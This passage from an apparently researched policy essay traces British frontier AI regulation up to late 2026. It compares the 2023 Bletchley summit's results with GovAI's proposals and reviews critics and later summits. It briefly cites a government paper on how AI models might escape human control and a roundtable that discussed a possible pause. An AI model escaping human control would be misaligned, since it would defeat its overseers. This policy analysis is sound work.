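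### What had become law by late 2026

British policy in 2023 included neither licensing nor mandatory information-sharing. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government's March white paper had called specific rules for foundation models "premature", and Sunak said shortly before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government accepted that all countries would eventually want some binding rules for the most capable models. Labour's manifesto that year promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies" developing these models, but the party did not introduce a bill once in office. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing foreign investment, especially from America.

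Their own proposals in 2025 were firmer in one way than *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung had co-written in 2023 mainly to prepare for the next generation of models. He, Ritchie and Rachman now thought that existing models already justified special rules, partly because OpenAI had rated its recent models as a medium risk for helping experts make known biological or chemical weapons.

However, they wanted milder rules. A new regulator would enforce three broad duties: avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect models from theft, and give regulators and users relevant information. Developers could largely decide how to meet these duties, and the plan did not include licences. The proposals were restrained partly because developers might leave a market of Britain's size if the demands went well beyond their existing practices. The AI Security Institute would remain a source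 of expertise separate from the regulator, so that it could keep cooperating with the companies.

The government still had no general AI bill in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the government's plans for new laws in May, describes AI legislation as "conspicuous in its absence". The government's tone changed in October, when Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised as AI minister to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, said the government would use a cyber security bill already under way to consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses.

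Within days the government proposed a new clause for that bill. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers would go well beyond the voluntary reports that Mulani and Whittlestone suggested, but would not amount to licensing.

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The government had no statutory right to examine models before release, no mandatory system for reporting incidents and no adequate power to stop a release. The committee wanted laws to fill these gaps and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Without such laws, the AI Security Institute depended on developers' voluntary cooperation, as the Taskforce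 had in 2023.

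## How the summit's results compare with GovAI's suggestions

GovAI put forward ideas for the summit early. *On the UK Summit*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, dates them to 10 July 2023, a month after Sunak announced the meeting and eight weeks before the government published its five objectives. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, drew on a small expert workshop that GovAI had organised without government involvement. The workshop met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Garfinkel and Heim did not present the ideas as a consensus or as GovAI's official position. They sorted them into six groups:

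1. shared statements and commitments from states, at a minimum one acknowledging that extreme risks from AI are a global priority;
2. the beginnings of new international institutions, which might do research, build expert consensus, set standards or audit models;
3. publicity for British policies, such as a system for evaluating models, plans for licensing, and guidance for developers on releasing models and scaling them up;
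4. commitments from developers, for example to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, or to pause if a model evaluation gave certain results;
5. wider understanding of AI's risks and of ways to govern it, partly through demonstrations;
6. annual summits and further discussions, perhaps with expert working groups.

The workshop's attendees also discussed at length whether Britain should invite China. Several thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks, since the OECD, the G7 and American-led meetings would probably exclude it. They argued that China could endanger every other country if it did not adopt responsible policies, and that export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay it. Chinese AI policy was also still taking shape, and they thought China would be more likely to accept rules it had helped to write. Fynn Heide, a GovAI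 research scholar who followed Chinese policy and the only attendee to give his name, argued that the summit could influence China for the better.

One attendee disagreed, saying that Chinese participation might put off other guests, cause arguments and make people reluctant to discuss some subjects openly. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller groups could hold side meetings, but accepted that inviting China would have drawbacks.

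### What the summit produced

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a shared statement, the Bletchley Declaration, on the first day. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they recognised the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. This comes close to the minimum Garfinkel and Heim had in mind, though the declaration was broader. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, a collection of academics' reactions, the philosopher John Tasioulas observed that the signatories had stretched "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals. He thought the declaration's value might be largely symbolic.

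China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Ritchie and colleagues write that some in the Conservative Party had opposed inviting China, but that Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also chaired one of the first day's eight roundtables, on unexpected leaps in AI's abilities. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met leading developers to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from that session, does not list China as a participant. The session was in effect the kind of side meeting that Garfinkel and Heim described.

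The summit did not create an international institution, but it did start Bengio's evidence review, which such an institution might have run. DSIT commissioned the review, at first called the "State of the Science" report, and representatives of the participating countries sat on its advisory panel. GovAI's Robert Trager, commenting for Oxford, thought the review could play a similar role to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the UN. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, left open whether countries would come to agree that they needed an international organisation.

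The UK government did more through its own policies. It launched the AI Safety Institute and, a few days before the summit, published guidance for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The guidance covers nine kinds of safety practice, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". A developer that follows this approach decides in advance how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it needs at each level of risk, and what it will do if those safeguards are not ready. Garfinkel and Heim had suggested guidance on this subject.

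The government announced no plan for licensing. Licensing was on the agenda of the roundtable about national policy, but the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) mentions only regulation in general, product safety laws and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, in its points from that discussion. Elsewhere at the summit, some participants suggested that developers might have to prove a model was safe at "gates" before they could release it, which is close to requiring a licence. The government listed this idea among the more ambitious policies to take up at later meetings.

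Developers made promises, though not the strictest ones that Garfinkel and Heim had listed. At the government's request, several published their safety policies before the summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies, and the chair's summary adds a seventh, Inflection. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the government's guidance and found that none met them all.

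On the second day, governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The chair's summary describes this as an agreement on "state-led testing" before release, but in the statement itself governments only "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing. The statement requires no tests and sets no penalty for a developer that refuses.

The participants also did not agree on a test result that would make developers stop work. In its guidance, the government suggested that each developer prepare to pause if a model reached one of the risk thresholds the developer had set itself before the promised safeguards were in place. Each developer would therefore pause alone, which is the difficulty that GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* had tried to solve. The roundtable on loss of control went slightly further. According to its summary, greater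 restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable.

To help participants understand the risks, the government published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a week before the summit, in addition to the Taskforce's demonstrations. The paper explains how language models work, why developers struggle to predict their abilities, and how the models might harm society, help criminals or escape human control, though it describes catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It is hard to say how much participants learned from the paper and the demonstrations.

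### Whether the match shows influence

Most of the six suggestions were at least partly carried out, but some describe what almost any successful summit produces: a joint statement, publicity for the host and a plan to meet again. The more distinctive suggestions are a better test of GovAI's influence. The summit did not produce licensing, an agreed trigger for a pause or a minimum budget for safety. It did bring guidance on scaling and an invitation to China, but the government could have got either idea elsewhere. At least one developer had published a scaling policy by September 2023, and other groups also wanted China to attend.

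The government's own objectives also overlap with the July post, except for the last, which was to show the good that AI could do. Garfinkel and Heim wrote first, so they could have influenced the objectives. But the government had already spoken in June of coordinated international action and a shared approach, and it would not have needed much help to develop these ideas into its September list.

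Other organisations gave similar advice, including the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) asked for a declaration, China's attendance, regular summits and a working group to design a new global agency. Two of its suggestions were closer than GovAI's to what happened. The institute told the government to ask companies for their safety plans in advance, and it proposed holding the next summit in May 2024, when the Seoul summit took place.

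However, the Future of Life Institute's advice was not entirely independent of GovAI's. The institute recommended Trager, Heim and Markus Anderljung as experts and drew on a paper by Trager and others for its proposed agency. GovAI's ideas might therefore have reached the government through the institute, or both organisations might have been repeating what many people in a small field already thought.

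The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, was more concerned with enforcement. In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, CLTR hoped for promises that outsiders could check and for governments to require reports from developers. It also wrote that it was speaking to several teams in DSIT and running workshops with the Office for AI. So GovAI was one of at least two outside groups advising the department, and CLTR described its contacts in more detail than GovAI did.

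The best evidence that GovAI had some influence is in the acknowledgements of *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a UK government document for the summit. The government thanks ten contributors, including GovAI, CLTR, the Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, for help that included commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. The government does not say there which practices GovAI suggested, if any, or whether officials accepted them.

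One part of the guidance closely resembles the reporting scheme that Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed on GovAI's blog in June. Under both, developers would report at the same stages and give many of the same details about computing power. The match is specific enough that coincidence is unlikely, but it is hard to say whether GovAI or CLTR deserves the credit, because Whittlestone worked at CLTR, which was discussing reporting requirements with officials.

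The guidance also cites *Frontier AI Regulation* in a footnote to the point that some training data may make a model more dangerous. The citation shows that somebody working on the document knew the paper, but not that it changed anyone's mind, since officials often decide what to write first and look for a reference afterwards. The guidance does not follow the paper on larger matters, using its own definition of frontier AI and leaving out licensing.

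The discussion paper contains less evidence of GovAI's influence. The UK government thanked eight expert reviewers, including Bengio and Paul Christiano, but did not mention GovAI. The paper's 279 notes cite several works by Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, and by Anton Korinek, its economist. But both men had jobs elsewhere, and officials could have read their work without speaking to GovAI.

### GovAI's verdict and its critics

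In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, GovAI's Garfinkel, Anderljung, Heim and three colleagues called the summit "largely a success" and praised the declaration, the developers' published policies and the new institute. According to *On the UK Summit*, Heim had also reviewed the July proposal after the event. The six were hardly neutral, since GovAI had recommended much of what they praised and, by its own account, one of them, Ben Clifford, had worked with the government on the summit.

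However, they noted that the declaration contained only brief goals for future summits and little about how to reach them. They also wanted a working group on whether the world needed new international institutions, so they thought the summit had not settled that question. Trager similarly wrote in Oxford's collection that countries still had no agreed way to set international standards for advanced AI or to oversee it.

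Several other Oxford academics objected to the summit's focus. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that by concentrating on frontier AI, the government was ignoring years of research on the harms of existing systems and using the frontier as an excuse not to regulate them. Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education, gave the example of surveillance, which already hurt marginalised groups. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thought technology executives were too prominent and called Sunak's interview with Elon Musk a mistake. CLTR had worried beforehand that company heads and national leaders would dominate the event.

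Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management, defended the summit. Killer robots were not at the top of his own list of worries, but he thought the alternative to Bletchley was "nothing at all" rather than a better event. He may be right, but that does not explain why the agenda had to be so narrow.

The participants discussed present harms. One of the eight roundtables, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, was about AI's effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality. In its published summary, the UK government recorded the view that frontier AI already posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group wanted governments to make better use of existing rules, such as those on privacy and liability, and to involve ordinary citizens in decisions about AI. The discussion paper has sections on bias,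 jobs and misinformation, and the new institute's remit included social harms.

The critics therefore have a stronger case when they say the summit did little about these subjects than when they say it ignored them. The summit produced no new rules on bias or surveillance, but it produced no binding rules for frontier models either, so it did not regulate future dangers at the expense of present ones. The complaint about focus applies more to GovAI's July post. Garfinkel and Heim were writing about extreme risks, and none of their six suggestions was specifically about bias, surveillance or jobs.

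### The summits since Bletchley

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024, France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. This schedule is close to the annual series that Garfinkel and Heim had suggested.

Developers made firmer promises at the Seoul summit than at Bletchley. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies for frontier AI, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Before the summit, Garfinkel and colleagues had recommended that companies commit to developing, sharing and following such policies. METR counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. The commitments were voluntary, like those at Bletchley. A first version of Bengio's report was also released at Seoul.

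Agreement between governments has been less steady. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not sign the Seoul declaration but signed the one in Paris. Britain and the United States declined to sign in Paris. The French and Indian organisers also dropped "safety" from the title, calling their meetings the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit respectively. Garfinkel and colleagues had warned that governments might keep attending while putting less and less into the meetings, particularly if they lost sight of the series' purpose.
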